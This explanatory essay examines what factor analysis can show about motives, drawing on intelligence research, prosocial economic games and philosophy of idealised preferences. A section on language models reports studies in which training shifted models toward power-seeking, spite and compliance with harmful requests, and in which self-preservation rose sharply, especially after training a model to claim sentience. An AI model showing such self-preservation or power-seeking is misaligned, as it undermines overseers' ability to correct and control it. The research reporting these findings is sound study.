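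When a confirmatory model fits, other models can fit equally well. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, point out that a model with five factors implies the same correlations as one that sorts people into six types. So we cannot tell from the correlations among the four acts whether everyone has both kindness and respect for rules to some degree, or whether there are three distinct kinds of people.

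Many researchers use *principal components*, the weighted sums that produced the eigenvalues, in place of factors. Components summarise all the variance in the measures, including whatever is peculiar to each one. Researchers can calculate them even from unrelated measures, which have no common factor. Borsboom (2006) notes that a component cannot cause the measures, since the researcher calculates it from them. A component made up of gifts, contributions and donations could be a useful score for generosity, but it could not explain why anyone gave.

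### Correlations without a common cause

A factor might be a cause, but correlations can also arise without a common cause. Researchers have shown this for intelligence tests, where people who do well on one test tend to do well on others.

Godfrey Thomson, who argued with Spearman for decades, proposed that each test draws on a random sample of many small influences, which he called "bonds". They might include inherited traits, pieces of knowledge and habits of thought. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap. If the tests draw on shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the bonds, the expected correlation is √(*p*₁*p*₂).

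This model reproduces the generosity example exactly. Suppose 100 small influences affect how people treat others, and that dictator gifts draw on 64 of them, contributions on 36 and donations on 25. Gifts and contributions will share about 23 influences (64% of 36, or 23.04). Dividing 23.04 by √(64 × 36) = 48 gives a correlation of .48. The same calculation gives .40 for gifts and donations and .30 for contributions and donations. Two people could be equally generous overall and have none of these influences in common. *Measuring mental capacity* calls the two models "statistically indistinguishable", though they imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

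Tredoux objects that chance alone doesn't produce Thomson's pattern, because Thomson also has to assume that every bond can help with any test. In his view, that makes each bond a small piece of general ability, and believing in many small general abilities is no better than believing in one large one. This is a fair criticism of Thomson's claim to have explained intelligence away. It matters less for motives, because a hundred unrelated habits and memories that each make a person slightly more generous do not add up to a single aim.

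Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, offer a different explanation, which they call *mutualism*. Abilities start out unrelated and help one another to grow. A better memory makes it easier to learn strategies, for example, and better strategies make memory more efficient. In their main simulation, each person has 16 abilities, and each ability has its own limit. Once growth stops:

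final level = own limit + .05 × (sum of the final levels of the other 15 abilities)

The limits average 3, so a typical ability ends up at 12, since 3 + .05 × 15 × 12 = 12. A person's limits are unrelated to one another, so without mutual help the final abilities are unrelated too. With mutual help, the correlations in a simulated group of 1,000 people were close to .5, and a one-factor model fitted well. The results looked almost the same when the researchers removed the mutual help and gave each person correlated limits, as in a theory of general intelligence. When they made the links stronger within four groups of abilities than between them, the usual test indicated four factors.

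In this model, the sum of a person's limits affects all her abilities, so one could call it a common cause. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that the same sum can have different origins. One person does well because her memory had room to grow, another because his language did, and nothing inside them corresponds to the factor on which they score equally.

Generous habits could develop similarly. Food bank volunteers meet people who ask for donations, and regular donors are invited to volunteer. After some years, volunteering and donating would correlate, even if most volunteers had started for companionship and most donors for the tax relief.

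Correlations can sometimes distinguish mutualism from a common factor, because the two produce exactly the same correlations only in particular cases, such as when all the abilities strengthen one another equally. If the abilities strengthen one another in a circle, no factor model is equivalent. Following people over time is more informative. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* draws on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took part twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than a general factor did.

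*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same in 227 children aged six to eight, and used a simulation to show that data of this kind could have favoured the rival theories. This is good evidence that abilities influence one another, although another factor, such as better schooling, might have improved both vocabulary and reasoning. Researchers could use the same design to test whether volunteers become more generous donors.

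### Differences between people and processes within them

A factor that causes differences between people may still not describe what happens inside any of them. Suppose half the people with a certain score on a generosity factor give to a beggar. Everyone with that score might give half the time when asked, or half of them might always give and the other half never. Borsboom and colleagues point out that a model of differences between people does not distinguish these possibilities. If researchers observe each person only once, both possibilities produce the same data.

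The number of factors may also differ between a group and its members. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations by Peter Molenaar and others in which each person's behaviour over time followed its own model, with one factor for some people and two or more for others. When the researchers analysed everyone at a single moment, a model with one or two factors fitted extremely well, even when it was wrong for most individuals.

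For example, suppose one woman gives more in every setting when she is in a good mood, so a single factor describes how her generosity changes from week to week. Another gives to friends when she feels affectionate and to charity when she feels guilty, and these feelings vary independently. If the first woman is also more generous than the second in every setting, comparing the two suggests one dimension of generosity, even though the second woman's giving varies along two.

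Borsboom and colleagues conclude that a factor can explain why one person acts differently from another, but that this alone is no reason to call it a cause of either person's acts. Weinberger objected that if a factor is a cause at all, it must be a cause within individuals. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credits this argument with spelling out the strong assumptions behind such models. Weinberger's requirement seems right for motives, because a motive has to produce a person's own acts. A factor that only ranks people is therefore not a motive. To find out whether the generosity factor is a motive, a researcher would have to observe the same people repeatedly or change something and see how they respond.

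### When a factor is real

None of this shows that factors don't exist, and Borsboom and colleagues themselves believe they do. They argue that anyone who estimates a person's position on a factor, and admits that the estimate could be wrong, has assumed that the person has a true position on it. Researchers do use the model this way, but the assumption could be mistaken, so their use of it is not evidence that the factor exists.

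Thermometers provide a better argument for realism. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, imagine collecting readings from several mediocre thermometers in different places. A factor analysis would recover temperature, a real property that causes all the readings. An index of the economy, by contrast, summarises how companies are doing but doesn't cause any of them to do well. The correlations may look similar in both cases, but we know that temperature is a cause because heating a room raises every reading, while holding one thermometer in a warm hand changes only that thermometer's reading.

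The same test is possible for generosity. In the example with loadings of .8, .6 and .5, suppose an appeal raises the factor by half a standard deviation and affects nothing else. Gifts should rise by .4 of a standard deviation, contributions by .3 and donations by .25. If only donations rise, the appeal has affected something specific to donating. On Thomson's account, changing one small influence should affect only the tasks that draw on it, although an appeal that strengthened many influences at once could look much like a change in a single factor. On the mutualist account, encouraging people to volunteer should raise their donations gradually, as volunteering strengthens the habit of donating.

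An intervention that changes one factor but not another is especially useful because it can also help us choose between rotations. Suppose a story about a family in need makes people donate more and help their neighbours more, but doesn't affect whether they return lost property or pay fares. Suppose also that a reminder that rules matter makes them return lost property and pay fares more often, but doesn't affect donating or helping neighbours. These results would be good evidence that two separate things influence this behaviour, and would favour the third solution in the table over the first, in which general decency affects all four acts.

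The researcher would still have to establish what those things are. The story might make people feel guilty, in which case the kindness factor would be a susceptibility to guilt. Factor analysis cannot replace Batson's experiments on helping, which addressed that sort of question by giving people a way to avoid guilt without helping.

### Shared motives and rare acts

Factor analysis can also miss a motive completely. Suppose every dictator cares about the stranger enough to give $2, and some give up to $3 more because they want to follow a norm of equal division. Correlations depend only on how far people are from the average, so subtracting $2 from every gift would not change the correlations. A factor analysis might find a norm-following factor, but it could not find the concern that everyone shares, even if that concern accounted for most of the money given. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues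 similarly argue that we could understand perfectly how people do arithmetic without knowing why some do it better than others.

An experiment can detect a shared motive because it compares situations. If dictators all gave $2 less when told the money would go to a machine, that would be evidence that they cared about the stranger, even if they barely differed in how much.

Rare acts cause a different problem. Suppose that 500 people in a group of 1,000 give to charity and 20 donate a kidney to a stranger, and that all 20 kidney donors also give to charity. The two acts could not be more closely related at these rates, yet they barely correlate, because 480 people give to charity and keep both kidneys. For yes/no acts with prevalences *p* (the rarer) and *q*, *A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data* (2024) gives a formula for the largest possible correlation:

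largest correlation = √(*p*(1 − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *p*)))

The correlation between two acts can reach 1 only if both are equally common. With prevalences of 2% and 50%, its maximum is √(.02 / .98), or about .14. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) concludes that the ordinary correlation is not a particularly useful measure for events of this kind.

Kidney donation would therefore have a tiny loading on a factor defined mainly by common acts, even if the same concern for others produced all of them. Several rare acts can still correlate strongly with one another, and may then form their own factor. Ferguson (1941), in *The Factorial Interpretation of Test Difficulty*, noticed that differences in difficulty between test questions similarly appear as additional factors. A researcher who found that kidney donation, rescuing strangers and giving away half one's income formed a separate factor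 might call it heroic altruism, even though these acts are set apart by how few people do them.

One remedy is the *tetrachoric* correlation. The researcher assumes that a person performs an act when a continuous underlying tendency passes some threshold, and that these tendencies follow a bell curve, then estimates the correlation between them. This removes the ceiling of .14, but the estimate depends on the bell-curve assumption and, for a rare act, on very few people. In the example, the estimated correlation is 1. If one of the 20 kidney donors had not given to charity, the estimate would be below .6.

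## What factor studies of behaviour have found

Most factor studies of human behaviour use common acts, such as sharing small sums of money with strangers. People who share in one game tend to share in others, but they are not especially likely to punish unfairness. People's descriptions of their own kindness poorly predict how much they share. Some researchers have named their factors after motives, but the evidence for those names is much weaker.

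### Fourteen measures of kindness

In *The Structure of Human Prosociality*, Böckler, Tusche and Singer (2016) looked for the components of *prosocial* behaviour, meaning behaviour that benefits other people. They gave 14 measures to 329 adults, looked for factors in the results from 187 of the adults, and checked those factors using the results from the other 142.

Participants played anonymous, one-shot dictator, trust and punishment games for real money. The experimenters simulated the other players without telling participants. In a maze game, participants raced to a treasure and could use their own keys to clear another player's path. They also divided small sums between themselves and real charities. In two tasks with imaginary money, they chose between ways of splitting it with another person and decided how much they would give up for acquaintances of varying closeness. Finally, they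 filled in questionnaires about their helpfulness, empathy and readiness to put self-interest before morality.

Several of the measures are differences between two scores. *Strategic giving* is the share of her money a participant gave when the recipient could punish her, minus the share she gave in the dictator game. *Reciprocity* is how much more often in the maze she helped a player who had already helped her. *Trust* is the amount she sent in a trust game minus the amount she risked in a similar gamble with a computer.

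| Factor | Measures, with loadings | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | Helping in the maze .67; generous splits of imaginary money .66; giving up less for more distant acquaintances −.60; dictator gifts .60; trust .42; donations .34 | 15% |
| Norm-based | Third-party punishment .88; second-party punishment .86; reciprocity in the maze .20 | 13% |
| Strategic | Strategic giving .82; sensitivity to the cost of helping in the maze .63 | 11% |
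| Self-reported | Helpfulness .76; empathy .76; self-interest before morality −.47 | 10% |

Böckler and colleagues propose that the first three factors reflect different motives. On their account, some people want to benefit others even when doing so leaves them worse off, some want to follow and enforce social norms, and some calculate what they will lose and gain by being kind.

### What the loadings are worth

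Giving to charity is perhaps the most obvious example of altruism on the list, but it has the lowest loading on the altruistic factor. Its loading of .34 means the factor accounts for about 12% of the variance in donations. Donations load almost as strongly on two other factors, the norm-based one (−.30) and the self-reported one (.29).

Reciprocity has a loading of only .20 on the norm-based factor, so the factor accounts for 4% of the variance in reciprocity. The other two measures are second-party and third-party punishment, so "punishment" would be a more accurate name for the factor. Böckler and colleagues chose "norm-based" because they regard punishing stinginess as a way of enforcing norms and returning a favour as a way of complying with them. If one motive drove both, people who punished more should also have returned more favours. But reciprocity correlated only .08 with second-party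 punishment and .05 with third-party punishment.

The high loadings are also less impressive than they look. Böckler and colleagues used principal components, which include whatever is peculiar to each measure. If a component is just the sum of two standardised measures that correlate *r*, the loading of each is:

√((1 + *r*) / 2)

The two punishment measures correlated .58, so the formula gives a loading of .89, close to the reported .88 and .86. But it gives .71 even for two uncorrelated measures. Strategic giving and sensitivity to cost correlated only .24, yet their loadings of .82 and .63 average about .73. A reader who saw those loadings without the correlation could easily think the two measures had a lot in common.

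### Subtracting one gift from another

The strategic factor has a further problem, because one of its measures contains another measure with a minus sign. Let *G* be a person's gift in the dictator game and *P* her gift when the recipient can punish her. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 1 and they correlate *r*. The covariance of *P* − *G* with *G* is then *r* − 1, and the variance of *P* − *G* is 2 − 2*r*. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives:

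correlation of *P* − *G* with *G* = −√((1 − *r*) / 2)

This correlation is negative unless the two gifts correlate perfectly. It is −.71 if the gifts are uncorrelated and −.50 if they correlate at .5. Böckler and colleagues report −.51 for their first sample. Their standard deviations imply that the two gifts correlated at about .29 and that gifts varied somewhat more when the recipient could punish. With equal variation, the formula would have given −.60.

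The −.51 figure would still be negative if nobody acted strategically, so its sign alone is not enough to conclude that generous people are less strategic. Suppose everyone ignores the threat of punishment and gives roughly the same in both games, with some random variation. Someone who happens to give an unusually large amount in the dictator game will probably give less in the other game and so get a low score for strategic giving, while someone who happens to give unusually little will probably get a high score.

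Böckler and colleagues noticed the problem. Dictator gifts had a loading of −.58 on the strategic factor, almost as large as their loading on the altruistic one. The researchers correctly attributed this to the subtraction and counted dictator gifts as altruistic. But they still included the negative correlation when they calculated the components, so counting the gifts as altruistic does not remove its influence.

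The averages are better evidence that some people give strategically. Participants gave a larger share of their money when the recipient could punish them, by 9.8 percentage points in the first sample and 4.1 in the second. The punishment game involved larger sums, so the comparison isn't perfect. But like Batson's experiments, it tests whether behaviour changes with the situation, and it doesn't depend on finding a strategic factor.

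### Checking the second sample

When Böckler and colleagues fitted their four factors to the second sample, the usual measures of fit were mostly good, but some of the standardised loadings were above 1, which is a sign of a Heywood case. Critics pointed out that the loading for strategic giving was about 9. Taken literally, that loading means that differences in the strategic factor alone would produce 81 times as much variance in strategic giving as the participants showed.

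The published correlations suggest what went wrong. Strategic giving and sensitivity to cost correlated .24 in the first sample and −.22 in the second. If both reflected a general tendency to calculate costs and benefits, they should have correlated positively each time. Reciprocity was again almost unrelated to punishment, with correlations of .07 and .02. Trust correlated .28 with donations in the first sample but was nearly unrelated to every other measure of altruism in the second.

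Part of the altruistic factor held up much better. Dictator gifts, helping in the maze and generous splits of imaginary money all correlated with one another in both samples, with correlations between .26 and .37. These correlations are modest, but the tasks look quite different, and the maze game doesn't involve dividing money. So people do seem to differ in a general willingness to give things up for strangers.

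A correction to *The Structure of Human Prosociality* acknowledges that the impossible loadings prevented a straightforward interpretation, and offers two new models. One keeps all four factors and avoids the impossible values by constraining some quantities to be equal. The other takes further methodological concerns into account and drops the strategic factor. The three-factor model is the better choice, because a constraint that prevents a loading of 9 is not evidence that two measures have a common cause when they correlate positively in one group and negatively in another.

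The critics also dropped the norm-based factor and reanalysed the remaining nine measures. They preferred a model in which one general prosociality factor affects both tasks and questionnaires, and a second factor affects only the tasks. This model fitted well in both samples, but in the second sample, a model with separate factors for tasks and questionnaires, which correlated about .5, fitted almost as well. The critics had also added some links between individual measures after seeing where simpler models failed. Nine measures may therefore be too few to show whether people have one general disposition to be kind or two related ones.

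### Altruism or equal division

Even the part of the altruistic factor that held up may not reflect altruism. In the task about acquaintances, the choice that counted as altruistic gave both people the same amount. A participant who follows a norm of equal division would choose it and also make large gifts in the dictator game. Trust is an even more questionable measure of altruism, because a player may send money hoping to get back more.

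Böckler and colleagues also found that women described themselves as more prosocial than men did (the correlation with being a woman was .30) but scored lower on the altruistic factor (−.23). They take this as support for the view that self-reports and behaviour have different motives behind them. Women may have described themselves too favourably, or men too modestly. But the questionnaires and the tasks also cover different kinds of kindness. Someone who spends her weekends looking after relatives can truthfully call herself helpful and still keep most of the money in a game with a stranger.

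People who scored higher on the altruistic factor also did slightly better on tests of intelligence and working memory. Böckler and colleagues connect this with the idea that altruism requires people to control selfish impulses. A simpler explanation for part of the link may be that players who find their way through the maze quickly are more willing to stop and help.

An intervention would provide better evidence about motives than these correlations. Böckler and colleagues describe an earlier study by Leiberg and others, in which people trained in compassion. The more they practised, the more their helping in the maze game increased, but practice did not affect how much their helping depended on its cost or on previous favours. This is good evidence that how much people help and how sensitive they are to costs and favours have partly separate causes. It doesn't show that compassion produces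 dictator gifts or donations, because those would also have to be measured before and after the training.

Böckler and colleagues call for more experiments of this kind, such as prompting people to think about care, norms, self-interest or power and seeing which factor changes. Their names for the factors are hypotheses until someone runs such an experiment. The names would be much more convincing if thinking about care raised every measure of altruism in proportion to its loading, and thinking about norms raised only punishment.

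### Cooperating and punishing

Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand had already found a similar pattern in a larger study of more than 1,400 people, *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable* (2014). Those who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others and to do so again later. Cooperation in the games was also related to how helpful people said they were and to whether they put in real effort to help, but not to whether they paid to punish people who broke norms.

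The theory of *strong reciprocity* holds that people who are willing to cooperate with others are also willing to punish those who don't, even when punishing leaves them worse off. If one disposition underlies both behaviours, people who punish more should also cooperate more. In Böckler and colleagues' data, people who punished a player for treating them stingily helped slightly less in the maze than other people. The correlations were −.26 in the first sample and −.17 in the second.

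A supporter of strong reciprocity could reply that a society needs enough cooperators and enough punishers, but that these can be different people. That is a reasonable theory of how cooperation survives, but it no longer explains cooperation and punishment by a single motive. The results also leave open what motivates the punishers. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues argued in 2012 that people who refuse unfair offers are asserting themselves and defending their status. Someone with that motive could pay to punish selfishness without being at all prosocial.

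*Econographics*, by Jonathan Chapman and colleagues, covers a much wider range of economic behaviour. They used an incentivised survey to measure 21 behaviours, including generosity, attitudes to risk and overconfidence, in a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, and reduced these to six components. If everyone's economic choices came from a few simple traits, such as general selfishness or general caution, we might expect fewer components. The components usefully summarise which choices go together, but they don't explain why people give money away.

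### What people say and what they do

Questionnaire measures tend to form their own factors, separate from measures of behaviour. In Böckler and colleagues' study, people who described themselves as helpful were no more likely than others to help in the maze, with correlations of −.02 in the first sample and .02 in the second. Self-described helpfulness correlated .19 with donations in the first sample, but only .07 in the second.

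The researchers could not say whether the self-reported factor arose because people differ in how favourably they describe themselves or because all questionnaires have a similar format. But the two tasks with imaginary money, which also cost participants nothing, grouped with the real games, so the researchers concluded that the pattern was specific to personality questionnaires rather than common to all self-reports. The content of the questionnaires may also play a part. Fassbender and Luhmann found in *A German adaptation of the prosociality scale* that the German version of the helpfulness questionnaire measures more than one thing, and that empathy seems to underlie the answers. That would help explain why people's scores on it correlate with their scores on an empathy questionnaire.

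Researchers have found similar gaps in other areas. For *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 people 39 measures of risk taking. They found a general factor, but it mainly reflected what people said about their attitudes and habits. Tasks such as choosing between lotteries were only weakly related to it and to one another. In *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* (2019), Ian Eisenberg and colleagues compared surveys of self-control with laboratory tests of it. The two were only weakly related, and the surveys were better at predicting outcomes such as people's health and finances.

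In a survey, a person sums up years of experience, while a task records what she does for a few minutes, perhaps while bored or confused. We would therefore expect the survey to be more stable and to predict more. This doesn't show that self-reports reveal people's real motives and that behaviour doesn't. Someone who accurately reports that she often gives to charity may still be wrong about why.

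Because of these gaps, researchers should be careful when combining evidence from questionnaires and tasks. If they factor only questionnaires, they will find patterns in how people describe themselves, which may not exist in what people do. If they include one or two tasks among many questionnaires, the tasks will probably have low loadings even if they measure something important.

### Working styles of AI agents

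Researchers have recently begun to use factor analysis on language models. Models are convenient subjects because researchers have complete records of what they do and can change them directly. But they share some problems with human subjects, including a gap between how they describe themselves and how they behave.

In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied records of 80 models working as *agents*, meaning that they carried out tasks in several steps, often using software tools. The researchers selected 27,803 records from a larger collection, covering tasks such as programming, research and customer service, and calculated 318 features of each record. Some features describe the agent's actions, such as how often it plans, and others describe its language, such as how often it uses the word "we".

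Zhao and colleagues looked for features that belong to the model and not to the task. They adjusted for the kind of task and for the software that ran the agent, then kept only features that were stable across examples of the same task, reasonably consistent across tasks, and different between models. This left 31 features of actions and 48 of language. They factored the two groups separately and found two factors for actions and four for language.

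| Factor | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Planful | States what it will do next at almost every step |
| Deliberate | Spends much of each step analysing what it has just observed |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with remarks such as "great" |
| Absolutist | Often uses words such as "not", "never" and "always" |

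Zhao and colleagues tested the factors' stability by removing each of 12 kinds of task in turn and repeating the analysis. They compared the loadings using *congruence*, which is 1 when two factors have loadings in the same proportions and 0 when the patterns are unrelated. The two action factors reappeared every time, with congruence of at least .97. The language factors were less stable. Only half of the repeated analyses produced four of them, and the congruence of the absolutist factor fell to .61 when the researchers left out software engineering.

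The stability of the action factors is less informative than it seems, because many of the features overlap. Suppose that one agent plans in 80% of its steps and another in 20%, whatever they did just before. Then the first agent will plan after 80% of its evaluations and the second after 20%, and the same will be true after reflections and decisions. These three features will correlate perfectly across agents, even though the agents differ only in how often they plan. Zhao and colleagues' features include all three, and 20 of the 31 action features concern planning or reasoning. A strong factor therefore results partly from counting the same thing in several ways, much as the subtraction in Böckler and colleagues' study produced a correlation of its own.

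The features also may not measure planning and reasoning accurately. Zhao and colleagues used another language model to label what the agents were doing. On a sample of 56 steps, its agreement with a human was .30, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For reasoning alone, it was .14. Factors based on these labels could still be very stable, because a labeller that repeats its mistakes will produce the same pattern each time. The sample is too small to tell how serious the problem is.

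The factors are best understood as styles of behaviour. An agent can state its plans because it is careful, because its developers rewarded it for doing so, or because it copied the habit from its training data. The name "Responsible" is particularly misleading, since an agent could thank the user at every step while ignoring what the user had asked for. Newer models tended to score lower on this factor (the correlation between score and release date was −.68), but this does not show that they have become less responsible in the ordinary sense.

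Zhao and colleagues also gave the models a human personality questionnaire. The models' answers were almost unrelated to their behaviour. For example, how energetically models behaved correlated at only .07 with their self-reported extraversion. The researchers compare this with correlations of about .30 between matching self-reports and behaviour in humans.

### Traits that change together

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) took three language models and tried to strengthen one trait at a time, such as cooperation, spitefulness or power-seeking. They did this by giving a model instructions, showing it examples or training it further. After each change, they measured how the model's other traits had shifted.

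Hunter and colleagues treated each altered version of a model as a separate person in their factor analysis, which gave them between 73 and 89 "people" for each original model. Across 19 traits, three factors accounted for about half of the variance.

- One factor groups narcissism, claims to be superintelligent, willingness to take risks, power-seeking and flattery.
- Another contrasts agreeableness and care for the user with punitiveness and spite.
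- The last groups honesty and humility, cooperation and following moral rules.

All three factors appeared in each of the original models, with congruence of at least .92. The agreement is impressive, although two of the three models are the same model before and after its developers trained it to be an assistant. Hunter and colleagues say that their names for the factors describe the traits with the highest loadings and do not imply a shared construct.

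The design addresses one weakness of studies like Böckler and colleagues', which rely on differences between people who may have grown up in different ways. If a researcher strengthens cooperation and honesty rises too, we know that something about the change affected both.

But a change may affect two traits without acting through a common cause. Hunter and colleagues point out that examples written to show one trait also contain hints of others. A set of cooperative answers may be unusually modest, so a model could learn both traits from it even if nothing inside the model connected them. Some of the traits, such as power-seeking and acquiring resources, are also close in meaning.

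Further training can also change a model in ways that have little to do with the content of the training examples. When Hunter and colleagues trained models on examples meant to show no particular trait, the models' traits still shifted. One model tended to become more like it was before its developers trained it as an assistant. The researchers subtracted the average shift for each method before looking for factors. But if some changes undid more of the assistant training than others, all the traits produced by that training could still rise and fall together.

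The effects of changing individual traits are hard to reconcile with simple motives. When Hunter and colleagues trained models on examples of cooperation, the models complied with more harmful requests and became more punitive. Cooperation groups with honesty and following moral rules in the factor analysis, so the training might have been expected to improve the models' behaviour. Perhaps the models learned to cooperate by going along with whatever a user wanted. That would fit the rise in compliance but wouldn't obviously explain the punitiveness.

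If two traits changed together because of a shared motive, strengthening either should usually strengthen the other. Hunter and colleagues tested this for two kinds of training. When they rewarded a model for showing a trait, the effect of one trait on another was a fairly good guide to the reverse effect, with a correlation of .56. When they trained it on examples, the correlation was only .18. So the factors may depend partly on how the researchers trained the models, not only on how the traits are connected.

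Self-preservation, which many people would call a motive, did not belong to any of the three factors (its highest loading was −.07). Yet it rose more than almost any other undesirable trait when the researchers strengthened traits that seemed harmless, and training a model to claim that it was sentient had an especially large effect. Someone relying on factor analysis could overlook a tendency like this because it doesn't vary consistently with a group of other traits.

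### One belief behind many decisions

A *latent variable* is any unobserved quantity, such as a trait or a belief, that a researcher uses to explain observations. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ask whether a single belief can explain many of a model's decisions about the same case. Beliefs matter here because we often have to know what someone believes before we can infer what she wants, as the story of Alice's poker hand showed.

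Smolin and Wilder gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in a game of deception was secretly the "werewolf", and which of two groups in a social science experiment would have the higher average result. The researchers asked 16 questions about each case. In three, the model had to say how likely something was, and in the other 13 it had to make a decision that should depend on that likelihood.

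Many of the decisions came with explicit payoffs. For example, a model might have to accept or refuse a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not. If the disease has probability *p*, the bet is worth 4*p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, so it is worth taking when *p* is above 20%. Other questions described the same choice in terms of penalties for mistakes, or just gave the rule that the model should act if the probability was above 20%.

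The researchers assumed that each case had a single degree of belief, *z*, and that the chance of a "yes" to any of these decisions rose with it:

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × (log-odds of *z*)

Here the log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), β measures how sharply the decision depends on the belief, and α sets the point at which the model switches between refusing and accepting. If β is 3 and α is 4.16, a model is equally likely to accept or refuse the bet when its degree of belief is 20%. It accepts 83% of the time at a degree of belief of 30%, and 8% of the time at 10%.

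To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the estimate accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variance in the remaining answers. It also predicted decisions in areas and with wordings they had not used to fit the equation. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second latent variable brought no detectable improvement.

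A model could fail this test, even though every question about a case concerns the same event. The weaker models received the same questions, and their answers fit together much less well. Some of them also needed a higher probability to take a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in other terms.

The belief is sometimes specific to one conversation rather than held by the model as a whole. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about a case several times before giving a probability. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on the reasoning it had just produced. A researcher who combines answers from separate conversations may therefore be averaging different beliefs.

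Smolin and Wilder's method recovers beliefs partly because it leaves little uncertainty about goals. In most of the decisions, the researchers told the model how good each outcome was. They also required β to be positive, which rules out an agent that tries to lose its bets, like Armstrong and Mindermann's minimiser. To study motives in a similar way, researchers would have to leave out the payoffs, establish what the model believes by other means, and test whether one set of preferences predicts its choices in new situations.

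## What idealised preferences are, and whether people have them

Philosophers disagree about how informed and reflective a person has to be before her preferences count as idealised, and different standards can imply different idealised preferences for the same person. Some economists doubt that people always have idealised preferences, because the facts about a person may not determine what she would choose if she made no errors of reasoning.

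### A smoker who wants to want to quit

Suppose a woman smokes 20 cigarettes a day. She enjoys them and doesn't want to stop, but she wishes she wanted to. Her wish is what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a *second-order* desire, a desire about one's own desires. On the main accounts of idealised preference, her idealised preferences are what she would want if something about her were different.

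The economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's *manifest* preferences from her *true* preferences. Her manifest preferences show in her behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless thinking or strong emotion. Her true preferences are the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. The smoker's true preference is to quit if she would choose that under these conditions. If she would instead weigh the pleasure against the likely loss of years and choose to smoke, her true preference is to smoke, even though she wishes she felt differently.

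Richard Brandt thought knowing the facts was not enough. In a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, the smoker would bring the facts to mind repeatedly and vividly, at the moments when they matter. Nobody would praise, shame or reward her, because only facts and logic should affect the outcome. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this process. The smoker's desire for a cigarette might not survive if she pictured a cancer ward every time she reached for her lighter. But nicotine could sustain the craving however vividly she imagined the ward, and Brandt's test would then count an addict's craving as rational.

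Peter Railton avoids this result by separating the self who gives advice from the self who receives it. On his account, the smoker's good is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of herself would want her actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller who craves milk, which would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. The smoker's informed self may not want a cigarette, but she knows that the actual smoker does. If the smoker would fail to quit by stopping suddenly, her informed self might want her to cut down first.

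Michael Smith also appeals to an ideal adviser, but his adviser's desires must be coherent as well as informed. She might lose a desire to smoke that fits badly with her hope of seeing her grandchildren grow up. Smith adds that all fully rational people would want the same thing for someone in the smoker's exact circumstances, including her tastes. Railton does not require this agreement, so the smoker's own adviser determines her good even if other informed people would advise something else.

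Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, proposed in 2004 that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. Roughly, this is what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more the people they wished they were, so far as their wishes then agreed. For the smoker, the change that matters most is becoming more the person she wishes she were. She wishes she were someone who wanted to quit, so extrapolation makes her more like that person before her wishes are counted. Her second-order desire therefore comes close to deciding the matter, whereas Harsanyi would treat it as one consideration among many.

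### Taking in every life

An adviser who compares the smoker's possible lives has to know what each would be like for her. In 1994 David Sobel argued that no one person could know this. Part of being a carefree smoker is never thinking about lung disease, and an adviser who knows the mortality statistics cannot experience that. Even if the adviser lived each life in turn, forgot it, and recovered all the memories at the end, she would remember her carefree years in the light of everything else she knew. Her view of them might also depend on which life she had led last.

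Connie Rosati raised a related problem in 1995. Appreciating different lives takes different personalities, and the traits that let someone enjoy a quiet life may prevent her from enjoying a reckless one. If we changed the adviser enough that she could appreciate both, the smoker could reasonably ask why this stranger should have any say over what is good for her. Sobel also suggested that an adviser used to far richer experiences might regard the smoker's life much as we regard life after a severe brain injury.

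A defender of idealisation can reply that an adviser may need only the information that bears on the choice at hand. Former smokers often compare life with and without cigarettes, although none of them knows every life she could have led. This seems a good answer for a single decision about smoking, but it is less convincing for choices that would change a person's whole character. It also requires some account of how much information is enough.

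### Why listen to an ideal self?

We trust a rested radiologist more than an exhausted one because a bone is either broken or not, and the rested one is more likely to be right. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch argued that many philosophers who appeal to ideal advisers cannot give a reason of this kind. If the smoker's good is just what her informed self would want, there is no separate fact about her good for that self to get right. Enoch suspected that these philosophers idealise because uncorrected desires give embarrassing results, a reason that does not follow from their theory.

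One reply is that information lets the smoker see what she is actually choosing. If she wants to smoke because she pictures a long and healthy retirement as a smoker, she wants an outcome that isn't available. Correcting her belief respects her desire, without assuming that the corrected desire reflects some further value. This reply justifies removing false beliefs, but it gives less support to Brandt's vivid repetition or Smith's demand for coherence, which may change what she cares about as well as what she knows.

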